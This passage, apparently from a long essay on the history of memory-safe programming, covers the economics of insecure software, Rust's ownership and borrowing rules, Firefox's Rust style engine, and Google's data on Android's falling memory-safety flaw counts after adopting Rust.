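These slowdowns come from tests that keep the processor constantly busy, so programs like the file server in the CCured study would slow down less. But CCured did not become widely used on such servers either.

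### Who pays for insecure software

A program that runs 10 percent slower may be worth using if it is much harder to attack. Whether anyone will accept the slowdown depends partly on who bears the losses from attacks. The security researcher Ross Anderson made this argument in a 2001 paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*, which attributed the insecurity of computer systems more to badly placed incentives than to a lack of technical knowledge.

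Part of the problem is that most buyers cannot check whether a program is secure, though they can tell at once if it is slow. Anderson compared software to the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof. If buyers cannot distinguish good cars from bad ones, they will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then have no reason to sell, and bad cars take over the market. Similarly, any software company can call its product secure, so a company that spends more on security cannot charge more for it.

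Software makers also do not bear most of the loss from attacks. Suppose adding bounds checks to a program would cost its maker $2 million in lost sales, and leaving them out would lead to attacks that cost $50 million. If users bear $49 million of this and the maker bears $1 million, in emergency repairs and bad publicity, the maker saves $1 million by leaving the checks out, but the maker and users together are $48 million worse off.

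Anderson's best-known example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, and rarely could. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had less fraud.

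Software markets also reward speed. People want the system that everyone else uses, so the first company to attract many users may keep them for years. Anderson thought it perfectly rational for such a company to release a product early and make it secure in a later version. By then the product has become legacy code, which makes switching expensive.

This account fits Microsoft's change of course quite well. The flaws had existed for years, but worms that made the news threatened the company's reputation with customers and gave it a reason to spend money on security. It also had a reason to prefer measures that wouldn't slow programs down enough for customers to notice. The account is less complete for free software. Most Linux distributions had no sales to lose, yet they too declined to slow programs down by 10 percent for full randomization. Their developers may have given more weight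 to a slowdown they could measure than to attacks that might never happen.

John Regehr, a computer scientist who studies flaws in C programs, considered that possibility in *Memory Safe C/C++*, a blog post prompted by the survey. He asked why nobody used the existing solutions in production if memory-safety flaws were so expensive. Perhaps the slowdown really did cost more than the flaws, or perhaps people only behaved as if it did because they felt the slowdown immediately and the effects of the flaws later. The tools might also have been too unreliable, or people might have been content with what had been good enough 40 years earlier.

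To find out, Regehr proposed that, as an experiment, a major free operating system such as Ubuntu should turn on the best available protection by default and let users with slow machines switch it off. He thought that with many users, researchers would soon reduce the slowdown. One reader commented that he would gladly accept a browser that ran at half speed if it were much more secure. Milo Martin, who had helped develop SoftBound, commented that he had heard people call any slowdown above 1 percent totally unacceptable.

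László Szekeres, the survey's main author, replied that no tool was ready. Full protection made programs two to four times slower. Tools that slowed programs less were incomplete, and those that slowed them least had serious problems with libraries. More than a decade later, *Compiler-Based Memory Safety Instrumentations in Practice* (Jung, Ritter and Hack, 2025) reported that researchers had produced many kinds of tools to catch spatial errors in C, but only a few were in actual use.

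## 2006 to 2018: Rust makes safety cheap to run but costly to learn

Garbage collectors suited business software but not kernels or browsers, and the tools that made C safe either slowed programs a lot or struggled with existing code. In 2006 Graydon Hoare, a developer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, started work on Rust, a language meant as a safer alternative to C and C++. He got the idea after a software crash put the lift in his apartment building out of service, according to GitHub's *Why Rust is the most admired language among developers* (2023).

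Rust was Graydon Hoare's hobby for its first three years. He recalled in *10 Years of Stable Rust* (2025) that it had almost no type checker and produced very slow programs. The compiler was already about as large as one unpaid person could manage. Mozilla funded the language from 2009 to 2020, and from 2012 it also funded Servo, an experimental browser engine written in Rust, where the designers could try out new features. Dozens of engineers worked on the two projects. They could draw on decades of academic research, including Cyclone, and on LLVM, a free set of compiler components that other companies had helped to fund.

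Rust 1.0 came out on 15 May 2015, nine years after work on the language began, and only then could outsiders rely on it to stay stable. Nearly 1,000 people had contributed by that point, and Hoare judged Rust programs fast enough to "regularly beat C++". He called Mozilla's long investment "very unusual, very improbable".

### A use-after-free in four lines

This short Rust program contains a use-after-free:

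```
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let third = &scores[2];
scores.push(40);
println!("{}", third);
```

The first line makes a list of three numbers. The second creates a reference called `third`, which holds the address of the last number (positions count from zero). The third line adds a fourth number to the list, and the last line prints whatever `third` refers to.

The list has room for only three numbers. To add another, the program has to allocate a larger block of memory, copy the numbers into it and free the old block. `third` still holds an address in the old block, so the last line would read freed memory.

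C compilers accept this mistake. The computer scientist Will Crichton wrote a resizable list in about 50 lines of C with seven memory bugs, including this one. The program compiles, with warnings for a few of the bugs. The Rust compiler rejects the four lines above, reporting that line 3 cannot change `scores` because `third` has borrowed it.

Rust manages memory through ownership. Each piece of data has exactly one owner, a variable, and the program frees the data when that variable goes out of scope. If the programmer assigns the data to another variable or passes it to a function, ownership moves there, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Brown University's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter in an online Rust textbook, explains that this prevents a program from freeing the same memory twice. Because the compiler can work out in advance when to free each piece of data,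 Rust doesn't need a garbage collector.

Programs would be clumsy if they could share data only by giving it away, so Rust also lets them borrow it through references. Any number of references may read a piece of data at the same time, or a single reference may change it, but never both. In the example, `third` borrows from `scores` on line 2, which makes the list read-only while the borrow lasts, but line 3 tries to change it.

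The loan lasts for the lifetime of the reference, which runs from its creation to its last use. Here the lifetime runs from line 2 to line 4, so line 3 falls within it. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the lifetime ends when the program prints 30, and the program can then safely add 40 to the list. Brown University's *References and Borrowing* describes these rules as permissions that exist only inside the compiler, so they take no time when the program runs.

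Programmers sometimes have to declare which inputs a returned reference may refer to. Suppose a function receives a list of names and a default name, and returns a reference to one of them. The compiler checks each call against the function's declared inputs and outputs, not the code inside, so it cannot determine whether the result refers to the list or to the default unless the declaration specifies this.

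### The running cost

Rust's main remaining run-time check is on array bounds, because the compiler often cannot predict which position a program will access. For data that several parts of a program need to share, programmers can also choose types that count references or track borrows while the program runs.

Bounds checks usually take little time. *The Case for Writing Network Drivers in High-Level Programming Languages* (2019) compared drivers for a network card and found that the Rust version needed 6 or 11 percent more processor cycles per packet than the C version, depending on the test, mainly because of these checks. Modern processors predict which way a program will go and continue without waiting, and for bounds checks the prediction is almost always right because the checks almost always pass.

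In a larger program the difference can disappear. The database company Readyset counted 1,227 bounds checks in a single lookup, then changed the Rust compiler to leave them all out. Readyset's *How much does Rust's bounds checking actually cost?* (2022) reports that one test took 18.9 milliseconds with the checks and 19.1 without, and another took 29.0 with and 31.9 without. The company attributed the differences to random variation.

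But a check inside a busy loop can slow a program more, because it may stop the compiler from rearranging the loop to run faster. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (Davis, Pai and Palit, 2026) compared C and Rust versions of 12 programs. For eight of them, at least one Rust version was within 10 percent of C's speed or faster. A simple sorting program, however, took 2.95 times as long in Rust as in C. The researchers then changed the compiler to check the bounds once before the loop, where possible, instead of on every pass, and the sorting program ran as fast as in C. Counting the best of several versions makes Rust look slightly better than it should, since a programmer may not think of the fastest one.

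Most of these overheads are far below the 116 percent average for SoftBound with CETS, though the sorting program's was higher before the change to the compiler. In *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* by Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026), which tested newer protections for C, Rust beat protected C in seven of nine tests, and the protected C programs were 1.5 to 4.5 times slower. Rust is therefore usually the faster way to get memory safety, but it may still be a few percent slower than unprotected C. *Safer at Any Speed* describes Rust programmers who bypass the bounds checks to get that time back.

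### Unsafe blocks

A programmer has to use an unsafe block to skip a bounds check. Rust has these blocks because some necessary programs cannot follow the ownership rules. For example, a lock lets several parts of a program change the same data in turn, but the compiler cannot confirm that they take turns. It also cannot check C code that a Rust program calls.

Earlier research languages had either forbidden such code or required programmers to write something close to mathematical proofs. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this may be why none had caught on. Rust allows such code but makes the programmer mark it as unsafe. According to *The Rustonomicon*, the Rust Project's guide to unsafe code, the usual rules still apply inside an unsafe block, but the programmer can do a few more things. The most important are following a raw pointer, an address that the compiler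 does not keep track of, and calling functions marked unsafe, including all C functions. The programmer can also use global variables that can change, and read memory that may hold any of several types of data. Finally, the programmer can vouch for properties that the compiler cannot check, such as whether a type of data is safe to pass between threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time.

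A careful programmer wraps an unsafe block in a function that callers cannot misuse. *The Rustonomicon* gives the example of a function that takes a list and a position. If the position is less than the list's length, an unsafe block reads that item without a further check. Otherwise the function returns nothing, so no caller can make it read outside the list.

If someone changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", the test will allow a request for position 5 in a list of five items numbered 0 to 4, and the program will read past the end. The mistake is in an ordinary line outside the unsafe block, so a reviewer who reads only the marked lines will miss it.

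Rust divides programs into modules that can keep data private, which limits how much code a reviewer has to check. For example, Rust's standard list type records how much memory it has allocated. If other code raised that number, the list could write beyond its memory, but only code in the list's module can change the number. A reviewer who has checked that module does not need to check the thousands of programs that use the list.

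This arrangement depends on the people who write the unsafe code getting it right, and by 2018 programmers had found several errors in Rust's type system and libraries. *RustBelt* gave the first formal proof that the approach could work. Jung and colleagues defined a simplified language with Rust's ownership, borrowing and lifetimes. They proved that its programs are safe if every library containing unsafe code meets a condition, and a computer checked each step of the proof. The condition differs for each library and follows from what the library guarantees to its users. They then proved that their versions of several standard libraries met it, including those for locks and reference counting.

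The proof left out some of Rust's features and covered neither the real compiler nor most libraries. Researchers have since found flaws in Rust's own standard library. But the proof showed exactly what anyone writing a new library would need to prove, and the work exposed a previously unknown error in Rust.

### Is memory safety the right line to draw?

Steve Klabnik, a programmer who has used Rust since 2012, argued in *Memory Safety is a Red Herring* (December 2023) that undefined behaviour matters more than the usual division between memory-safe and memory-unsafe languages. Strictly speaking, no program is safe, because Python programs often call C code and every program has to call an operating system that is not memory-safe. A program has undefined behaviour when it does something for which the language sets no rules, so anything may happen next. This can occur anywhere in C and C++,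 but in Rust it can start only in code that somebody has marked as unsafe.

Data races, like memory errors, can cause undefined behaviour. A data race occurs when two threads use the same data at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and nothing coordinates them. In C++, a data race makes the whole program's behaviour undefined. In Go, which counts as memory-safe, the usual result is a wrong number, such as 998 instead of 1,000. Klabnik later added that some races in Go are more dangerous. Rust's borrowing rules prevent data races by not allowing two threads to hold references to the same data if either thread can change it.

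Klabnik's point about language design is a good one, but it matters less to the case for switching. He accepts that if memory errors cause 70 percent of security flaws, it makes sense to concentrate on them, and he doubts that warnings about undefined behaviour would have persuaded as many people. A program with no undefined behaviour can also still be incorrect. *The Rustonomicon* notes that deleting a company's production database counts as "safe" in Rust.

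### Firefox's style engine

Mozilla's first big success with Rust came from preventing data races. A browser's style engine works out the font, colour and spacing of every element on a page. An element's style depends on the element that contains it but not on the elements beside it, so a computer with several processor cores could style many elements at once. Mozilla tried twice to build a parallel style engine in C++ and abandoned both attempts.

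The third attempt put Servo's style engine into Firefox. It shipped in November 2017, and its 85,000 lines of Rust replaced about 160,000 lines of C++, according to Goregaokar's *Fearless Concurrency in Firefox Quantum* (2017). CSS-Tricks quoted Mozilla's Lin Clark as saying the engine could run 2, 4 or even 18 times faster. Amazon's homepage loaded 30 percent faster, a smaller gain because styling is only part of loading a page.

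The engineers had also had years to learn from the earlier failures, so Rust may not be the only reason they succeeded. But the bugs they found suggest that it helped a lot. The new engine sometimes had to call older C++ code, and this regularly exposed C++ threading bugs that were hard to notice and trace. Goregaokar, who worked on both Rust and the engine, wrote that such bugs were basically never a problem in the Rust code.

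Mozilla replaced its old engine, which still worked, to improve performance rather than security, according to *The Story of Stylo*, a talk by the Mozilla engineer Josh Matthews. Safety made a faster design practical, and Mozilla's users could notice the speed.

### Joining Rust to C++

The style engine being replaced made up less than 2 percent of Firefox's nine million lines of C and C++. The new engine had to exchange data with the rest of the program, and much of the work of switching went into that exchange.

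The engineers wrote a matching C declaration for every Rust function that C++ code needed to call, and updated it by hand whenever the function changed. A tool produced the declarations for calls from Rust to C++, but it was very slow. Calls between the languages also took longer than calls within one, because the compiler could not merge the two pieces of code. The engineers could avoid these slower calls by letting Rust read and write C++ data directly, but this risked breaking rules that the C++ functions would have enforced.

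Rust's protection stopped wherever the engine called C++. One C++ function looked up the top element of a page and saved the result for later calls, which was safe only if one thread called it at a time. According to Matthews, the team used an analysis program to follow every path from the Rust code into C++ and report dangerous writes. It found more than 30 existing hazards.

Rust's standard library also lacked features that Firefox needed. The old engine relied on close control of memory, and many users had 32-bit Windows, where programs run out of memory more easily. Rust's library gave programs no way to recover when an allocation failed, so Mozilla wrote its own version of one of the library's main data structures. Compiling was also slow. On a 2015 MacBook, the largest package took a minute and a half to compile for testing and 6 minutes 35 seconds for release.

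### Learning Rust

Programmers also had to learn to write code that the compiler would accept. Crichton thought the effort worthwhile for large programs, but described having to fight the part of the compiler that checks borrowing, first while learning its rules and later while working around their limits. The rules were stricter in 2015. Version 1.0 treated a reference as in use until the end of the block of code that contained it, so it would have rejected the four-line program even with the last two lines swapped. When the compiler rejected a program, beginners had to work out whether the program was dangerous or the rules were too strict.

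Firefox's developers seem to have coped well with learning Rust. Goregaokar reported that they enjoyed it, and that many found ownership close to how they already thought about memory in C++. But they were experienced browser programmers, and Rust's designers worked for the same company. A team with neither advantage probably needed longer.

Other teams also had fewer libraries to work with. When version 1.0 came out, Rust had about 2,000 packages, compared with more than 180,000 ten years later, and no standard way to write fast network software. Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey had found that libraries influenced the choice of language more than anything else. There were also few Rust programmers to hire, so a company that chose Rust would often have had to train its own staff. Even in 2025, Hoare put Rust at about 3 percent of the programming-language market.

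The obstacles remained a decade after Rust 1.0. Light Blue Touchpaper's *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* introduced a February 2025 article by 21 authors from universities and industry. In their view, Rust and other strong protections were entering critical software but struggling to spread widely because of real costs, possible disruption and unclear market demand.

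AI coding agents have since made Rust much easier to take up. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026), the language designer Niko Matsakis argued that agents and Rust suit each other, because the compiler's strict rules keep an agent from going wrong and an agent makes it easy to try an unfamiliar language. He quoted David Tolnay's report that engineers at Meta had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. Part of that increase may be due to people producing more code overall with AI, since TypeScript, a language for web software, was growing even faster at Meta.

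## 2018 to 2025: large companies count the flaws and change how they write new code

Mozilla put Rust into Firefox mainly to make the browser faster. Larger software companies became interested in Rust after they counted their own security flaws by cause.

### The 70 percent counts

Microsoft's security response team has examined every flaw reported in the company's products since 2004. In a 2019 conference talk, Microsoft's Matt Miller said that about 70 percent of the flaws the company had patched over the previous 12 years were memory-safety flaws, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) also put the share at about 70 percent each year, even though the company had changed its compilers, trained its programmers and given them many tools for finding mistakes.

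Gavin Thomas, who wrote the Microsoft article, doubted that more tools would help. Some took a month or two to learn, and others overwhelmed programmers with crash reports. He argued that a programmer's job is to write features, and that a language that rules out memory errors would shift the work of preventing them to its designers. Many Microsoft teams already used C# for new features. Thomas suggested Rust for programs that needed the speed and small size of C++.

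In 2020 the Chromium project, which develops the browser underlying Google Chrome, published a similar count, *Memory safety*. It covers 912 security bugs of high or critical severity in the stable version of the browser since 2015. Around 70 percent, or about 640, were memory-safety flaws, and half of those were use-after-free errors.

Microsoft counted every flaw that it fixed and listed as a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws), while Chromium counted only serious flaws. Both counts come from companies with a lot of C and C++ code, so they don't describe software in general.

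A share of patched flaws also covers only flaws that somebody found, and the way people search affects what they find. Fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, is especially good at exposing memory errors, so a company that fuzzes heavily may report a higher share of them. The share also doesn't show how many flaws there are. If a company fixes 70 memory-safety flaws and 30 others one year, and 70 of each the next, the share falls from 70 to 50 percent without any improvement in memory safety.

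Patched flaws are also a poor measure of harm, because attackers use only some of them. Miller observed that widespread attacks had become the exception, which he credited partly to mitigations, yet memory-safety flaws still made up about the same share of patched flaws. They seem to make up at least as large a share of the flaws that attackers do use. Google (2024) estimated that they were 75 percent of the flaws used in zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch is available.

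### Containing the flaws gets expensive

The mitigations that spread in the 2000s added almost no overhead to running programs. Chromium also relied on one with more overhead, the sandbox, which runs risky code as a separate process with few permissions to limit what an attacker who takes over the code can do. The project's "Rule of 2" let a piece of code do at most two of three things: handle input from strangers, use an unsafe language, and run with high privileges. C++ code that read files from the web therefore had to run in a sandbox.

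Each sandbox needed its own process, which took up memory. On Android phones, extra processes made the system close background apps and browser tabs far more often. The rule also kept Chrome's developers from releasing some features, because starting another process sometimes used too many resources. The project concluded that removing bugs at their source now took fewer resources than any other way of staying ahead of attackers.

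Its engineers considered many ways to do this, including garbage collection for C++, a ban on ordinary C++ pointers, and safer languages wherever they would fit. A safer language could even make code run faster. According to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Chromium's QR code generator became 20 times faster once it was in Rust and could run without a sandbox.

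### Android changes its new code and keeps the old

Google has published much more detailed results for Android, its phone operating system. Android's upper layers already used Java and the similar language Kotlin, but the lower layers were in C and C++ because they needed direct control of the hardware and predictable speed. Around 2019 the Android team began shifting new code to memory-safe languages. Google said it did this because memory-safety flaws were becoming more costly and complex to manage.

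The team chose Rust for the lower layers. Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) announced support for the language after 18 months of preparation. The work of switching included maintaining new compilers and libraries, updating the testing systems and training programmers. Google expected Rust to take several more years to spread through the system.

The Android team left most of its old code unchanged. Google judged that rewriting tens of millions of lines was infeasible even if every engineer on the team worked on it. Rewriting also seemed a poor use of effort, since about half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old. Google instead worked on making it easy for Rust to exchange data with C++ and Kotlin, which had taken so much effort in Firefox. It gave the Rust Foundation $1 million towards this work.

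Google (2022) reported that Android 13 was the first version in which most of the new code was memory-safe, much of it Java and Kotlin. But in the lower layers, Rust made up about 21 percent of new code, and the rest was C and C++. Android then contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust, including the component that stores encryption keys. In *Rust in Android*, Jeff Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android at Google, compared the lines that the company's own programmers added to the platform, minus those they deleted. He found that Rust had drawn level with C++ in 2024 and slightly overtaken it in 2025.

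Over the same years, the number of memory-safety flaws in Android's security bulletins, the company's regular lists of serious flaws, fell sharply:

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |

The number of memory-safety flaws rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many flaws of all kinds. In 2025 their share of all flaws fell below 20 percent for the first time.

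The fall in the memory-safety share of flaws overstates the early improvement, because flaws of other kinds increased. In 2019, the 223 memory-safety flaws were 76 percent of the total, which implies about 70 flaws of other kinds. By 2022 there were about 150. Had the other kinds stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2022 would have been 55 percent instead of 36. The number of memory-safety flaws is better evidence of the improvement, and it fell by 84 percent in five years.

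In another way, the share understates the benefit. Memory-safety flaws made up 36 percent of the flaws listed in 2022, but 86 percent of the critical ones and 89 percent of the remotely exploitable ones. Google says this is because most other flaws give an attacker something specific, such as access to one kind of data, whereas a memory-safety flaw may give control of a whole process and everything it can reach.

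The 2025 share may not hold for 2026. Android's updates for November 2026 alone fixed more than 200 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), while the bulletins of 2019 to 2022 listed around 20 a month.

### Why flaws become rarer as code ages

Android's strategy depends on old code becoming safer without a rewrite. Suppose that every flaw has the same chance of being found each year, regardless of its age, and that programmers fix each one when it is found. The number of flaws then decays exponentially, and the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/L), where L is the average number of years a flaw survives and e is about 2.718.

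Google used an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, based on Android and Chromium. After five years, e^(−5/2.5), or about 13.5 percent, of the flaws are left, so five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than when it was new. Google also gave a more cautious figure, based on an independent study that found an average lifetime of about 4.1 years, of e^(5/4.1) ≈ 3.4 times fewer.

An example shows why it makes sense to start with new code. Suppose programmers add 100 memory-safety flaws to a system each year and find and fix 100 a year. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, the system contains about 250 at any time. Suppose all new code is then memory-safe and nobody touches the old code except to fix flaws. After five years, about 34 of the 250 are left, and people find about 14 a year instead of 100. If flaws last 4.1 years on average, the system starts with 410 and still has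 about 120 after five years. Rewriting the old code would remove the remaining flaws sooner, but rewriting an old line in a safe language would avoid far fewer flaws than writing a new line in one.

The independent study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), covered 5,914 flaws from 11 free software projects written mainly in C and C++. For each flaw, the researchers found the change that fixed it and traced the affected lines back to the changes that had probably introduced it. They checked the method on 1,171 flaws of known origin, where it overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, a range that included 98 percent of the flaws.

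The average varied greatly between projects, and so does the benefit of waiting. The last column below applies the formula to each project's average:

| Project | Average lifetime of a flaw | Reduction in flaws after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 days | 11 times |
| Firefox | 1,339 days | 3.9 times |
| All flaws in the study | 1,501 days | 3.4 times |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 days | 2.9 times |
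| OpenSSL | 2,602 days | 2.0 times |

In OpenSSL, the library that contained Heartbleed, half the flaws would still be there after five years. In *A practical guide to transitioning to MSLs*, Vander Stoep (2025) recommends that software makers in general change only how they write new code, arguing that this can greatly improve security without many years of rewriting. This advice suits a project like Chromium much better than one like OpenSSL, which may have good reason to rewrite its most exposed parts.

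The formula also has weaknesses. A flaw disappears only when somebody finds and fixes it, so an abandoned program does not become safer with age. And the study could measure only flaws that people had found. Two of the longest-lived flaws, each more than 13 years old, seem to have come from the Linux kernel's code for USB devices. A researcher fuzzed that code in 2017 and reported a batch of flaws, then found more in 2019. If many old flaws are hard to find, old code is less safe than the formula suggests.

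Flaws may also look short-lived because the code is young. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of flaws closely followed the average age of a project's code, and that both were rising in most of the projects where they compared the two. But flaws did not last as long as ordinary lines of code, so some of the decay appears to be real. Within a project, memory-safety flaws lasted about as long as other kinds, so it is reasonable to apply the overall average to them.

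In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues reached a compatible result using 22 years of data on the operating system OpenBSD and nine years on Firefox. Both became less vulnerable over time, but their developers were not necessarily writing more secure code. Fixing old flaws had helped, while programmers apparently kept adding new ones.

### Google's simulation

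Google illustrated the argument with a simulation of a growing system whose programmers switch to a safe language and leave the old code in place. The system doubles in size every six years, and flaws last 2.5 years on average. The switch follows an S-shaped curve over ten years. By the final year, the system contains more unsafe code than at the start but significantly fewer memory-safety flaws, because most of the unsafe code is old and people have already found most of its flaws.

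These assumptions also explain why the improvement starts slowly. Halfway through the switch, after five years, half of the new code is safe. But the system has grown to 2^(5/6) ≈ 1.8 times its original size, and programmers write proportionately more new code each year. Since half of it is unsafe, they are still adding unsafe code at about 90 percent of the original rate. A company that judged the policy at this point might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

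The simulation shows that the strategy can work if its assumptions hold. Google based the numbers on Android and similar projects of its own, so the simulation is not independent evidence for those assumptions.

### Other reasons for Android's improvement

Android did better than the simulation. In fact, it did so well that the change of languages probably cannot explain the whole improvement.

If Android's programmers had added no memory-safety flaws after 2019, and flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to 223 × e^(−3/2.5) ≈ 67 in 2022 and 223 × e^(−5/2.5) ≈ 30 in 2024. The actual counts were slightly higher, at 85 and about 36. Yet Android 13, in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was in a memory-safe language, and Google's programmers were still adding about as much C++ as Rust in 2024. Either Android's flaws last much less than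 2.5 years on average, or something besides the switch to safer languages also reduced their number.

Google had been improving its C and C++ code at the same time. It introduced Scudo, a memory allocator that makes many memory errors harder to exploit, and several tools that detect such errors on users' phones. It also fuzzed more of its existing code. These measures can prevent flaws from reaching users, but they also uncover old ones, which temporarily raises the count.

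In 2022 Google acknowledged that the correlation didn't necessarily mean causation and that other factors, including software tools, might have contributed. But it argued that the tools alone could not account for the change, because other projects had adopted them without a similar shift away from memory-safety flaws. In 2024 it suggested that its work on C and C++ might explain why Android had done better than the simulation. The change of languages was probably a major cause of the improvement, but the published figures don't show how much each measure contributed.

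### Less rework in Rust

Vander Stoep called Rust's effect on the speed of development the biggest surprise. By 2025 Android's programmers were writing enough Rust to compare it with C++ on several measures:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Rollbacks, for medium and large changes | about 4 times fewer |
| Time in code review | about 25% less |
| Revisions before approval | about 20% fewer |

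A rollback is the emergency removal of a change that has caused an unexpected problem. It can delay other teams' work and force a team to rebuild the system and investigate what went wrong, so the fourfold difference in rollback rates probably matters more than the shorter reviews. In 2024 Google had said only that Rust's rollback rate was less than half that of C++.

To make the comparison fair, Vander Stoep grouped changes by size and counted only those by Google's own Android programmers, many of whom worked in both languages. Rust needs slightly fewer lines than C++ to do the same thing, so a Rust change of a given size tends to do a little more. Rust's advantage in revisions had lasted since 2023. Its advantage in review time grew considerably between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep thought might be because the team had gained experience with Rust.

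This is much broader evidence than Phipps's comparison of C++ and Java, which covered one programmer's work. But nobody assigned tasks to the two languages at random. Programmers are more likely to choose Rust for a new component, and a change to a new component is often easier to review and less likely to break something than a change to an old C++ program that many other programs depend on. Those who volunteered for Rust may also have been unusually able or careful. A comparison of changes by the same people to components of similar age would be more convincing.

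The measures also start when a programmer submits a change for review, so they leave out the time spent writing it, which may be longer in Rust, and the time spent learning the language. Still, Rust would have to slow programmers down a lot to outweigh a fourfold reduction in rollbacks. For a team that has already switched, developing in Rust may well be cheaper than in C++, even without counting the security benefits.

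### One near-miss in five million lines

Vander Stoep estimated the vulnerability density of Android's Rust code at 0.2 known memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate comes from a single flaw in about five million lines.

That flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a program that decodes a type of image. An unsafe block could write past the end of its memory, and an attacker might have used this to run code on the phone. The Hacker News (2025) reported its severity as 8.1 out of 10 on a standard scale. Google fixed the flaw before it reached a public release. The Scudo memory allocator would also have protected phones that used it, because it places forbidden regions of memory around data, so an overflow causes a crash instead of silent damage. Such a crash helped the engineers notice the flaw.

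A single flaw is consistent with a wide range of underlying rates. If flaws turn up independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of seeing at most one flaw is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 2.5 percent when m is 5.57. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−m), which falls to 2.5 percent when m is 0.025. The 95 percent range is 0.025 to 5.57 flaws in five million lines, or about 0.005 to 1.1 per million. Even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than 1,000 per million.

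The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Suppose it is two years old on average. If the average flaw lifetime is 2.5 years, people would have found 1 − e^(−2/2.5), or 55 percent, of its flaws. If it is 4.1 years, they would have found 39 percent. Correcting for this would raise the Rust estimate from 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.5. The correction could be larger if people search Rust code less thoroughly because they expect to find few flaws.

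The figure for C and C++ is more doubtful. In 2022 Google reported more than one flaw per thousand lines in "many" of Android's C and C++ components, including those for media, Bluetooth and short-range payments and tags (NFC). These components handle data from outside the phone, which makes flaws in them dangerous and gives people more reason to look for them. At one flaw per thousand lines, Android would have had 20,000 memory-safety flaws in, say, 20 million lines of C and C++. Yet the bulletins listed 223 in 2019, and ten years at that rate would total only about 2,200.

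The bulletins leave out less serious flaws and those that Google catches before release, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But 1,000 per million probably describes the riskier components better than Android as a whole. Even at 100 per million, C and C++ would have 500 times as many flaws per line as Rust, which has an estimated 0.2 per million.

The result also answers a common worry about unsafe blocks, which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or about 200,000 lines. At the C and C++ rate of 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, that code would contain 200 flaws. Even at 100 per million it would contain 20, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggested that unsafe blocks have fewer flaws than C code because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, programmers can examine each block largely on its own, and reviewers look at them more closely. For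 instance, the Rust code for Android's ultra-wideband radio had two unsafe blocks in 2022, and the extra attention they received led engineers to find and guard against a possible race condition.

All these figures come from Google, which chose Rust and has promoted it. It would be a better test if an outside team searched the Rust and C++ code equally hard. But even if Google's estimate was ten times too low for Rust and ten times too high for C++, Rust would still have about 50 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line.

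### Who paid for the repairs

Anderson had argued that software makers neglect security because others bear most of the losses. Google bore an unusually large share of the cost of Android's flaws. It wrote much of the code, paid outsiders who reported flaws, and had to fix and test the code. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* also describes millions of crashes a day on users' phones in code not written in Java or Kotlin. Google traced most of these crashes to memory errors. Google therefore paid for the switch to safer code but also received much of the benefit, because the Android team had fewer flaws to fix, fewer crashes to investigate and fewer changes to roll back.

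A company that sells software to others has to guess whether its customers will pay more for memory safety, but Google could justify adopting Rust by its own savings, even if phone buyers knew nothing about it.

Google's size also helped. Meyerovich and Rabkin had suggested that programmers undervalue many language features because they cannot see the benefits. Google kept records of thousands of changes and hundreds of flaws, so it could see the difference between languages. A company that fixes two serious flaws a year would need many years to notice even a large improvement. Google could also spread the cost of new tools and training over many programmers.

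Microsoft owned its code and paid for repairs, but that alone did not move it to a safer language. It had patched its products for years, with memory-safety flaws making up about 70 percent of the total, before it began to explore Rust publicly in 2019. For most of that time it had no practical alternative for its lowest-level code, since Rust 1.0 came out only in 2015.

Even on Android, chip and device makers supply their own low-level code, often with custom modifications, and the Android Open Source Project's documentation describes a high density of memory-safety flaws in this code. Those companies pay to test and fix it, while phone owners bear the losses from attacks. Google's compatibility rules "strongly recommend" that device makers use tools to find memory errors during development, but Google cannot rewrite their code or choose its language.

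## 2022 to 2026: security agencies call for memory-safe languages

By 2022 Microsoft and Google had published their counts of memory-safety flaws, and Android's programmers were writing much of their new code in safe languages. Outside browsers and operating systems, few software makers had done anything similar. On 27 October 2022 about 25 people from government, industry, universities and charities met online to discuss what was holding the rest back.

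Consumer Reports, the American consumer group that hosted the discussion, reported that engineers often treated memory safety as urgent but business executives did not. People from industry said companies had no social or commercial incentive to fix a problem of this size, so they would need either regulation or a reward from the market. Students learned C because they thought it would get them jobs, which left fewer people for companies that wanted to hire Rust programmers.

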